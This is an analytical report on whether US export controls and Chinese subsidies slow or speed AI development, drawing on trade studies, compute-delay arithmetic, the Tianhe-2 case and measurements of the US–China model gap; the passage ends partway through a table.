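# Whether export controls and subsidies measurably change the pace of AI development

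## What a change of pace means and how it could be measured

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses. Subsidies are public money or tax relief for a firm or project, given as grants, cheap loans, tax credits or state purchases of shares. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments usually use export controls to slow a rival and subsidies to speed up their own developers.

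Export controls and subsidies both act largely through compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs of AI progress. Governments can influence compute more easily than algorithms or data because it depends on physical goods from a handful of suppliers. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) notes that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and that in 2022 most AI chips came from American firms such as Nvidia.

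The United States began by restricting individual Chinese firms. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, moved to restrict the compute used for frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability of their time. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats that step as the decisive one. Further restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024. China was spending public money in the same years, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. This was the third round of state-led investment in a decade, according to *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chinese chip output since then is the joint result of US policy to limit it and Chinese policy to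 increase it.

### From policy to capability

Export controls and subsidies can affect the pace of AI development only indirectly. They first have to change the supply of chips or money enough to change which projects developers start, postpone or abandon. Those project changes then have to affect what models can do, and when.

An effect at one link of this chain does not prove an effect at the next. A trade dispute between Japan and South Korea is a well-studied example. In July 2019 Japan announced that exporters would need individual licences, in place of bulk licences, to send South Korea three chemicals essential for making chips. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimated that Japanese exports of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, fell by 87.9 per cent. They found no such fall for the other two, although Japan had supplied 88 per cent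 of South Korea's imports of photoresist, so for two chemicals out of three the rule did not even cut supply. Korean buyers found other sources in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and Korean firms' domestic production went up after the controls. Anyone who had looked only at the customs figures for hydrogen fluoride would have expected the opposite. (The Korean government had also raised its subsidies for domestic production of the chemicals, so even here a control and a subsidy ran together.)

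Something similar may have happened in AI. A July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers concluded that controls on chipmaking tools had severely hindered Chinese chip production, but that controls on chips had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. It also cited media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused. If that is roughly right, China could have lost the idle chips, a large share of its supply, without stopping any projects.

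A firm may take a subsidy and build a factory it had already planned. A subsidy can therefore change the pace of AI development only through what economists call additionality, the part of the subsidised activity that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the subsidy.

### Three meanings of pace

People who argue about whether a policy "slowed AI" often make different comparisons. Some ask whether one country's developers, such as China's, reach a given capability later than they would have without the controls. Others compare countries by the capability gap, the number of months by which one group's models trail the leading ones. Still others ask whether the world's most capable models arrive earlier or later than they otherwise would.

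A policy can easily have different effects on a country's pace, the gap between countries, and the arrival of the world's leading models. If export controls delay Chinese developers by six months, and also delay American developers by two because American chip firms lose sales and spend less on research, the gap widens by four months and the world's leading models arrive two months late. If an American subsidy brings American models forward by three months and has no effect in China, the gap widens by three months, although neither country has slowed down.

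How much the controls damage American chip firms is a separate, unsettled question. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, models the revenue, research spending and jobs those firms would lose if some or all of their sales to China stopped. The controls could also speed up development at the frontier, since chips that cannot go to China can go to American developers. After Japan imposed controls on exports to South Korea, Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6 per cent.

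Expressing a capability gap in months requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, a model 7 points behind the leader is six months behind. The best score among models without such reasoning rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 7 points would amount to 14 months. A gap measured in months can therefore shrink because the leading models improve faster, even if the gap in points stays the same.

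### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Each of these questions requires comparing the world as it is with a counterfactual nobody observes, the world without the policy. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against relying on anecdotes, because the outcome depends on the market, the complexity of the technology, the target country's skills, and how the rule is drafted and enforced.

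The simplest estimate compares the pace of progress before and after a policy. This works badly for AI because the pace also changes for other reasons. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale and found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In a before-and-after comparison, any subsidy that started that spring would have appeared to cause the increase. Their method for detecting such changes also found an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none.

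Difference-in-differences takes the change over time among firms or goods affected by a policy and subtracts the change among similar ones that were not. If research spending rises by 10 per cent at the affected firms and by 25 per cent at the others, the estimated effect is minus 15 percentage points, even though the affected firms are spending more than before. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the policy, which is most believable when the line between them is nearly arbitrary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared goods covered by a 2007 American rule with goods that only just fell outside it. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* used a rougher dividing line. It sorted chip companies by what their managers said on earnings calls, then compared research spending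 and patent filings in the two years before and after the controls. A company that never mentioned the controls may still have been affected by them, for instance by gaining customers that a competitor lost.

Two difference-in-differences studies of the U.S. Entity List, which names foreign firms that American companies may not supply without a licence, reached opposite conclusions about its effect on patenting. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, looked at companies on China's stock exchanges and found that listing raised patent applications and research spending. *China US Decoupling*, using an international patent database, reports that listing reduced both the number and the quality of patents. The choice of firms and measures appears to matter a great deal, and neither result shows when an AI model was released.

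Where a policy affects only one country, analysts can estimate what would have happened without it by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of untreated cases that followed the same path as the treated one before the policy. This can work for a chemical or a factory type, but it looks close to hopeless for national AI development. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 per cent to China. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, but it shows clearly enough that no mix of the remaining countries could stand in for either.

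An event study follows the treated group period by period before and after the policy date. If the treated and comparison groups began to diverge well before that date, something other than the policy was probably the cause. Anticipation of the policy is a common source of error. Korean imports of photoresist from Japan spiked in July 2019, the month of the announcement, which is consistent with buyers stocking up. Purchases brought forward in this way make the following months look worse than they are. Financial economists run event studies on share prices over a few days around an announcement. These measure investors' expectations of a firm's profits rather than the capabilities of its models.

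When a question has no usable comparison group, simulation is often the only option. The analyst models how compute would grow with and without a rule and calculates the difference. The assumptions determine the result, so a simulation is most useful when it shows which assumptions matter most.

Insider testimony is another source of evidence. In a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said his firm's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. This is good evidence that the controls affected a leading developer's plans, but it doesn't show how large the effect was, and a founder who wants more chips has some reason to overstate the problem.

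### Compute delay

Compute delay is how much later a country or firm reaches a given amount of compute because of a policy. In an example from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, a country reaches in June the level it would otherwise have reached in March, a delay of three months. ChinaTalk applied the measure to the November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

Suppose available compute starts at C and multiplies by g each year, so that after t years it stands at C × g^t. A policy now leaves only a share s of it. The country gets back to the level it would have had at time t after a further d years, when

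s × C × g^(t+d) = C × g^t.

C and t cancel, which leaves g^d = 1/s. Taking logarithms gives

d = ln(1/s) / ln(g).

For a loss of one third, s is 2/3 and ln(1/s) is 0.405. With compute doubling every year, the delay is 0.405/0.693, or 0.58 years. The table gives the delay in months for this loss and some larger ones.

| Share of compute lost | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
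| One half | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Nine tenths | 39.9 | 25.2 | 17.2 |

The faster compute grows, the shorter the delay a given loss causes. The estimated delay is therefore sensitive to g, and the published growth rates measure different things. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with companies' systems growing 2.7-fold and the public sector's 1.9-fold. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. According to two November 2026 headlines on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, and compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. At these rates, losing a third of one's compute causes a delay of between about three months and more than seven. None of these figures is specific to China, and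 the formula requires the restricted country's own growth rate.

The formula also assumes that the share disappears at once. Most export controls leave installed chips in place and block only new ones, so the delay builds up over time. If g = 3 and a rule blocks a third of all additions, the country reaches the level it would have had one year after the rule 3.1 months late. The delay then rises towards 4.4 months as the old chips become a smaller part of the total.

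The effect of a subsidy can be calculated the same way, as time gained instead of lost. If public money adds 10 per cent to a country's compute, the country reaches each level ln(1.1)/ln(g) years earlier, or about one month at g = 3. If half of that compute would have been added without the subsidy, the gain is about two weeks.

A policy that lowers g itself is a different matter. Controls on chipmaking equipment could work like this, if they reduce how fast a country can expand its own production year after year. Let growth fall from g to h. The level due at time t now arrives at t × ln(g)/ln(h), so the delay is

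d = t × (ln(g)/ln(h) − 1),

which grows in proportion to t. A drop from 3-fold to 2.5-fold growth costs 2.4 months on the level due after one year, 7.2 months after three years and about a year after five. Early on, such a policy looks weaker than a one-off loss of a third of all compute. Before the end of the second year it has overtaken it.

### From compute to capability

A four-month delay in a country's access to compute does not necessarily delay its models by four months, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better algorithms and training data. To measure how fast this happens, Ho and colleagues first estimated how much capability extra compute adds on its own, using three families of Meta models, each family trained with one recipe at different sizes. They then attributed the rest of frontier models' progress to better methods.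 Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 6-fold a year. The estimates differed widely among the three model families, and the full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no improvement, to 50-fold.

Other estimates are at least as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as poor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200.

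If a developer's compute grows g-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls a-fold a year, its effective compute grows by a factor of g × a a year. Cutting its compute to a share s of what it would have had then delays capability by ln(1/s)/ln(g × a) years. With g = 3 and a = 6, losing a third of compute delays capability by 1.7 months, although the developer needs 4.4 months to make up the lost compute itself. The capability delay is 2.7 months at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for a and 1.0 month at the high end.

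Delays of this size are hard to detect. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 162.5 points. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for that score spans 6.4 points, which is five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Averaging over many models helps, and some errors cancel when one model is compared with another, but noise could still hide a real delay of one or two months for years.

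The short capability delays assume that better methods keep arriving at the same rate and work equally well with little compute. This assumption may be too favorable to the restricted country, because finding better methods requires experiments that use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a model in which experimental compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. On a steady path in such a model, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, so a policy that lowers g for everyone would also lower a. A follower is less affected because it can borrow methods that others discovered.

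Some methods also deliver their full benefit only at scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer reduced the compute needed 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. The experiments behind this idea were tiny by current standards, so the strength of the effect at the frontier is uncertain. If it holds there, a country short of compute would also gain less from better algorithms.

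Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, can bring a follower close to the leading models with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capability for 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation does not by itself give anyone a capability that no existing model has. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute because of distillation, the general advantage of going second, and the possible theft of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model).

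A lower cost of reaching a given capability does not by itself close the gap between leading developers and followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of improved efficiency. The access effect lets a developer with a moderate budget eventually train a model that once required a huge budget. The performance effect lets a developer with a huge budget use the same improvements to move further ahead. A follower may therefore match last year's best models soon after the leader built them and remain just as far behind the leader's current models.

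Both training and running a model take compute. ChinaTalk notes that even distilled or stolen models need large amounts of compute once they serve many users, so an export control that barely delays a country's best model could still delay that model's widespread use.

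## Earlier export controls on China: the 2007 dual-use rule and the 2015 supercomputer chip ban

The United States restricted technology exports to China long before it targeted AI chips. Two earlier controls are useful because each allows a fairly good guess at what would have happened without it. In 2007 the US government restricted some dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) but left out others it had originally planned to include. In 2015 it blocked exports of American processors for a Chinese supercomputer whose builders had already set a target year for installing them.

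Both cases are also relevant to the common argument that export controls speed up the industries governments want to slow down, by pushing the target country to innovate.

### The 2007 rule and Chinese patents

BIS published its draft rule in July 2006, listing 77 product categories defined by six-digit customs codes. After public comments, officials reviewed each item's military use, how much of it American firms exported, and whether other countries sold it too, and they dropped 18 categories. The final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59, which ranged from jet engines and machine tools to ball bearings. An American exporter now needed a licence to send these goods to China if it knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. Many exporters could not work out their customers' ties to the Chinese military and avoided any sale that might get them into legal trouble.

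Liu and colleagues counted a Chinese firm as affected if it had imported goods in any of the 59 restricted categories before 2007. The comparison firms had imported goods in at least one of the 18 dropped categories and none of the 59. The data cover about 10,000 manufacturers, mostly from 2000 to 2013.

Their regression models an outcome, such as a firm's research and development (R&D) spending in a given year, using four components. The first is a fixed level for each firm. The second is a fixed level for each county in each year, which accounts for local booms and subsidies. The third adjusts, separately in each year, for the firm's earlier sales growth, research spending, patents and inventors. The fourth is a term that applies only to affected firms from 2007 onwards, and its coefficient is the difference-in-differences estimate.

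| Outcome | Change in the share of firms with any (percentage points) | Change in the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +2.9 | +41.6% |
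| Active inventors | +2.3 | +30.4% |
| Related patent applications by domestic suppliers | +4.4 | +361% |

The affected firms lost most of their American supply of the controlled goods and did not make up for it elsewhere. Their total imports of these goods fell by more than half. They also did more research and patented more, including in areas unrelated to these goods. Private firms account for this result, and the sample contains too few state-owned firms to tell whether they responded the same way.

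Some of the percentages sound larger than they are. Many firms in the data have no patents or imports in a given year, so Liu and colleagues used a scale that works like a logarithm but can include zeros. The percentages describe a typical firm on that scale, and China's total imports of these goods did not fall by 89.5 per cent. A 41.3 per cent increase in patents means roughly one more application a year for every ten firms.

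The last row of the table covers Chinese companies that made the controlled goods and sold them to affected importers. The 361 per cent increase amounts to 0.07 applications per supplier a year, or one extra application for every 14 suppliers. The suppliers' R&D spending did not measurably rise. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same suppliers served the same customers in earlier years. This may inflate the estimate, because the 2014 suppliers include companies that won customers by developing a good substitute after 2007 but exclude those that tried and failed.

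It seems likely that the rule led affected firms to patent more, but it is less certain by how much. Officials did not choose the 18 dropped categories at random, and their buyers may have differed from other importers in ways that affect innovation. But the two groups' research and patenting had followed parallel paths before 2007 and diverged soon after the rule. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm to a very similar comparison firm, patenting still increased significantly but R&D spending did not. When they instead built a weighted comparison group, R&D spending increased significantly, but the increase in all patents was too small to distinguish from zero. They attributed the weaker results of this second check to its much smaller sample. They also tested whether firms were simply patenting copied foreign technology. This seems less likely because Chinese law has since 2008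 required an invention to be new worldwide, and the number of applications that examiners later granted also rose.

### From more patents to faster progress

The affected firms could have filed more patents without becoming more capable than they would have been with American goods. A firm that has to develop a machine tool it used to buy will spend more on research and file more patents, and may still end up with a worse tool. The increase in unrelated patents suggests that the firms were doing more than replacing American goods. Even so, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or led to substantial gains in productivity.

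A difference between two groups of firms is also weak evidence of an effect on the whole country. Suppose an affected firm and an unaffected one have ten inventors each, and the affected firm hires one away from the other. It now has 10 per cent more inventors and the other firm has 10 per cent fewer, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 20 percentage points, although the country still has 20 inventors. The method can also underestimate an effect. If the rule had prompted Beijing to raise research funding for all manufacturers, both groups would have gained and the estimate would have left out that shared gain.

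AI developers also probably depend more on chips than most buyers of the 2007 goods depended on those goods. The affected firms' sales were only about 3.4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and that estimate is statistically weak. Firms that lose most of their American supply but keep nearly all their sales have either found substitutes at home or can manage without. To reach the same capability at the same time, an AI developer that loses half of its compute needs methods twice as efficient as those it would otherwise have had. DeepSeek's efficient models are the usual example of such a response, but a rise in patent applications cannot show whether extra research has produced a gain of that size.

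### What happens to firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule cut firms off from some of their inputs. The Entity List is much harsher, because in practice a listed firm's American suppliers need a licence for everything that US export rules cover, and officials start from a presumption of denial for most Chinese firms. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimated how being listed affects a company's finances.

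Of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list, they studied the 149 with enough financial records between 2012 and 2024. They compared the firms added to the list each year with firms not yet on it, giving more weight to comparison firms that had resembled the listed ones beforehand. In the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than expected from the comparison, total assets 36 per cent lower and employment 33 per cent lower. The loss of revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure includes only firms listed before 2020. Profit and solvency showed no clear change.

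The sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, so it misses any that collapsed quickly, which would understate the damage. But a listed firm can also move its business to a new company, and Albertson and colleagues could not observe how often this happened. If the same engineers keep working under another name, the collapse in the listed firm's accounts greatly overstates the country's loss.

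A firm can shrink and still invent more, so these losses do not contradict the increase in patents after 2007. Albertson and colleagues did not measure innovation, but they cite four studies that found more research, patenting or innovation among firms after listing. In their own data, the value of intangible assets, which include patents, fell sharply and then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. For an AI developer, shrinking might well matter more than the extra invention, since a company with half the revenue has less money for compute. The study's estimates cover blacklisted firms, not controls on a class of goods such as AI chips.

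### Where China bought instead

The damage from an export control also depends on whether the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, as Korean chipmakers did when Japan restricted photoresist. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether buyers found other suppliers after four rounds of American semiconductor controls between June 2020 and November 2023.

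The study used monthly data on exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, in 32 product categories, from 2017 to August 2024. For each round of controls, it compared the change in exports of the controlled products to China with the changes in exports of the same products to other countries and of other chip-industry products to China. A worldwide slump in memory chips or a general slowdown in China would therefore not count as an effect of the controls.

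American chip exports to China fell by between 22 and 36 per cent, depending on the method, though the lower estimate is only weakly significant. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that the loss was comparable to an export tax of about 4 to 7 per cent. Exports of the most advanced chips almost certainly fell further, because the customs categories also include ordinary chips that the rules did not restrict. Other countries did not measurably fill the gap. Their chip exports to China did not change significantly overall, and Taiwan's fell by about 26 per cent.

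The pattern was the opposite for chipmaking equipment. American equipment exports to China did not change significantly, but those of the other exporters rose by 66 per cent on average, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union, 94 per cent for Singapore and 65 per cent for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 38 per cent, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to Taiwan's close ties to the American chip industry.

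China was also spending heavily on chip factories during these years and would have bought more foreign equipment anyway. When Bonnet and colleagues controlled for changes in Chinese demand across broader product groups, their estimated increase for equipment fell to about 37 per cent. The timing also suggests some stockpiling. Chinese firms reportedly hurried to buy in 2023 because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce their own controls.

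China therefore found no foreign replacement for the chips that American firms stopped selling, just as Chinese firms had found none for the 2007 goods. The two cases probably differ in how easily buyers could make the goods at home or do without them, since a ball bearing or a lathe is far easier to make than a leading AI chip. For equipment, the unilateral American controls seem to have led buyers to purchase some machines from other countries and others earlier than planned. Trade figures do not record how the buyers then used the machines.

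### The Tianhe-2 upgrade

None of these averages shows when a particular project got finished. Tianhe-2, a supercomputer at the national centre in Guangzhou, comes closer because its builders had a plan with a date. The machine took first place in 2013 on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of its speed came from Intel accelerators, extra chips that take over the heavy arithmetic from the main processors. According to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*, the original plan was to swap these for a newer Intel model, Knights Landing, and to have the first supercomputer above 100 petaflops in 2016. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.)

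In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added eleven names to the list. Four were Chinese: the National University of Defense Technology, which develops the Tianhe supercomputers, and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau had found that they were involved in activities contrary to American national security and foreign policy interests. Some later accounts date the ban to April 2015, two months after the rule.

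The university replaced the Intel accelerators with its own chip, the Matrix-2000. Feldman's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017) reports that this would raise the machine's peak speed from 54.9 to 94.97 petaflops. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reports that the work was about a quarter done in September 2017 and that the builders expected to finish that November.

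If they met that date, the upgrade came between 11 and 22 months late, depending on when in 2016 it would otherwise have been ready. Some of this delay might have happened anyway, since the original plan relied on Intel finishing its new chip on time. The Chinese chips added about 40 petaflops, slightly less than the 45 that The Next Platform gives for the original plan with Intel chips.

Peak speed also overstates the replacement's practical performance. A Matrix-2000 could do about 23 calculations in the time it needed to fetch one byte from memory, according to insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017), so programs that move a lot of data would have run far below the peak. The upgraded machine was also only partly Chinese, because it kept its old Intel main processors.

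The Matrix-2000 looks like a case of an export control inducing innovation. insideHPC, citing tweets by Satoshi Matsuoka, who had toured the machine, reports that the chip took a little over two years to go from design to working board. This is consistent with work starting soon after the ban, though it may have started earlier. Without the ban, Tianhe-2 would very probably have used Intel's chips instead. The ban therefore seems to have led to a new Chinese chip and also delayed the project that needed it. Both critics of export controls, who point to the chip, and supporters, who point to the delay, are right about this case.

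### Sunway TaihuLight and the national effect

China still had the world's fastest supercomputer during the delay. In June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight, at the national centre in Wuxi, entered the TOP500 in first place, with 93 petaflops on the standard test and a theoretical peak of 125, according to the SC Blog (2016). Slides by Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's editors, show the old Tianhe-2 in second place. TaihuLight ran on Chinese processors, which some people might take as proof that the American ban had backfired within 16 months.

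The February 2015 ban is very unlikely to have prompted the development of TaihuLight's processor. The machine's developer, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, had been building computers around its own ShenWei processors since at least 2011. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* describes how it developed TaihuLight's much faster chip over the following five years. CDRinfo reports that TaihuLight was already due to get the new ShenWei chips, and judges that the ban probably did not affect its schedule. If the Matrix-2000 took more than two years to get from design to board, another Chinese team could hardly have designed a processor and filled a whole supercomputer with it in the 16 months after the ban. This evidence is indirect, but it all suggests that the project began before the ban.

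Since TaihuLight would have existed anyway, the ban delayed China's reaching 100 petaflops by an estimated five months at most. That assumes the upgraded Tianhe-2 would have passed that level in January 2016, the earliest date the plan allows. If the upgrade had come in the second half of the year, TaihuLight would have got there first and the ban would have caused no delay.

The result is similar for total capacity. From June 2016 until the upgrade, the two machines had a combined peak of about 180 petaflops, instead of the 225 they would have had with Intel's chips, a loss of one fifth. At the 1.9-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues found for public-sector supercomputers, that loss equals a delay of about four months. This is a rough figure, because the growth rate comes from a later period and the two machines were only part of China's computing capacity. But it is much shorter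 than the delay to the Tianhe-2 upgrade, because the ban affected only one of two large projects.

The February 2015 rule did not name TaihuLight's developer or the centre in Wuxi. From October 2022 the United States controlled exports of advanced chips to buyers throughout China, and also controlled equipment for making the chips, so a second project was much less likely to be unaffected.

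## The 2022 and 2023 chip controls and the gap between US and Chinese models

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell an AI chip to any buyer in China if the chip reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could do each second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second on the links through which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, reached both limits. It could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 scored about 15,800, and its links ran at 900 gigabytes a second.

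According to AI Frontiers, US officials had been following the scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger training runs produce more capable models. If the pattern held, developers without the best chips would fall behind. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so Chinese designers could not simply order equivalents from Taiwan.

### A year of near-equivalents

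Because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, for Chinese customers. In 2023 it sold them the H800, an H100 with slower links. Both chips kept their full speed on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so Nvidia could legally sell the H800 even though its processing performance was more than three times the limit.

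Slower links between chips lengthen training because developers split the work of training a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait. Engineers can avoid much of this idle time by rearranging the work, as DeepSeek later did with its H800s.

In October 2023 BIS removed the limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip, so that sellers could not replace one large chip with several small, dense ones. In the year between the two rules, Chinese developers could buy chips nearly as good as the ones the first rule banned, so that rule alone probably reduced their compute only a little.

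### When the shortage began

Chinese firms used the year to stock up on chips. By August 2023, four of the largest internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most for delivery in 2024. In November, after the second rule, Tencent told investors it had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its model. Alibaba cancelled the spin-off of its cloud business the same week and gave the chip controls as a reason.

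The clearest complaints about access to chips came in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng said the chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem. In early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its models, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve all its users. AI Frontiers also cites a Tencent Cloud executive who said in 2025 that chip shortages could slow the adoption of AI.

These dates suggest that a binding shortage began during 2024, and earlier for firms without a stockpile. Training a model takes months, so the first affected models would have come out in late 2024 or 2025. This is a rough estimate, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they hold. But measuring the effect right after October 2022 would probably be about two years too early.

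### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far on its capabilities index and counts how long ago the leading American model's score was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

The 14-month gap comes from the start of the series. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, so developers elsewhere were slow to pass it too. The first Chinese model to pass it did so about two months after the first model from any country.

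Small changes in the scores can move the gap by months. In the table published with the seven-month estimate, the best Chinese score at the end of 2025 was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in April 2025, so the gap on 31 December was eight and a half months. Epoch AI later re-estimated its scores, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5, within a point of both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The first American model clearly ahead of it was now GPT-5, from August, which reduces the gap on 31 December to less than five months.

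The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

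p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which every 200 extra points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. The estimated eight-month gap is based on DeepSeek V4's similarity to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

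DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 scored 97 per cent on competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 78. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot easily train for a private test.

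### Why 2.7 per cent can mean five months

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, describes the same gap as effectively closed. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7 per cent.

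That percentage means very little because Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the differences between players matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

The 39-point lead looks larger when measured in months. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, gaining 39 points takes a little over five months, which is within Epoch AI's range. The "2.7 per cent" and "seven months" figures therefore seem to conflict mostly because they use different units.

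Arena scores show Chinese models catching up since 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that in May of that year GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. With a gap that large, users would prefer GPT-4 about 85 per cent of the time. By February 2025 the lead was down to 5 points. But votes on everyday questions cannot separate two models that both answer them well, even if one is far better at hard tasks. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena scores by training on data from the site.

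### Readings since July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of web-page coding. Axios (2026) covered the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. The blogger scaling01 calculated the gap in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

| Index | Method | Gap in months |
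|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Release dates of the closest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines for each country | 2.9 |
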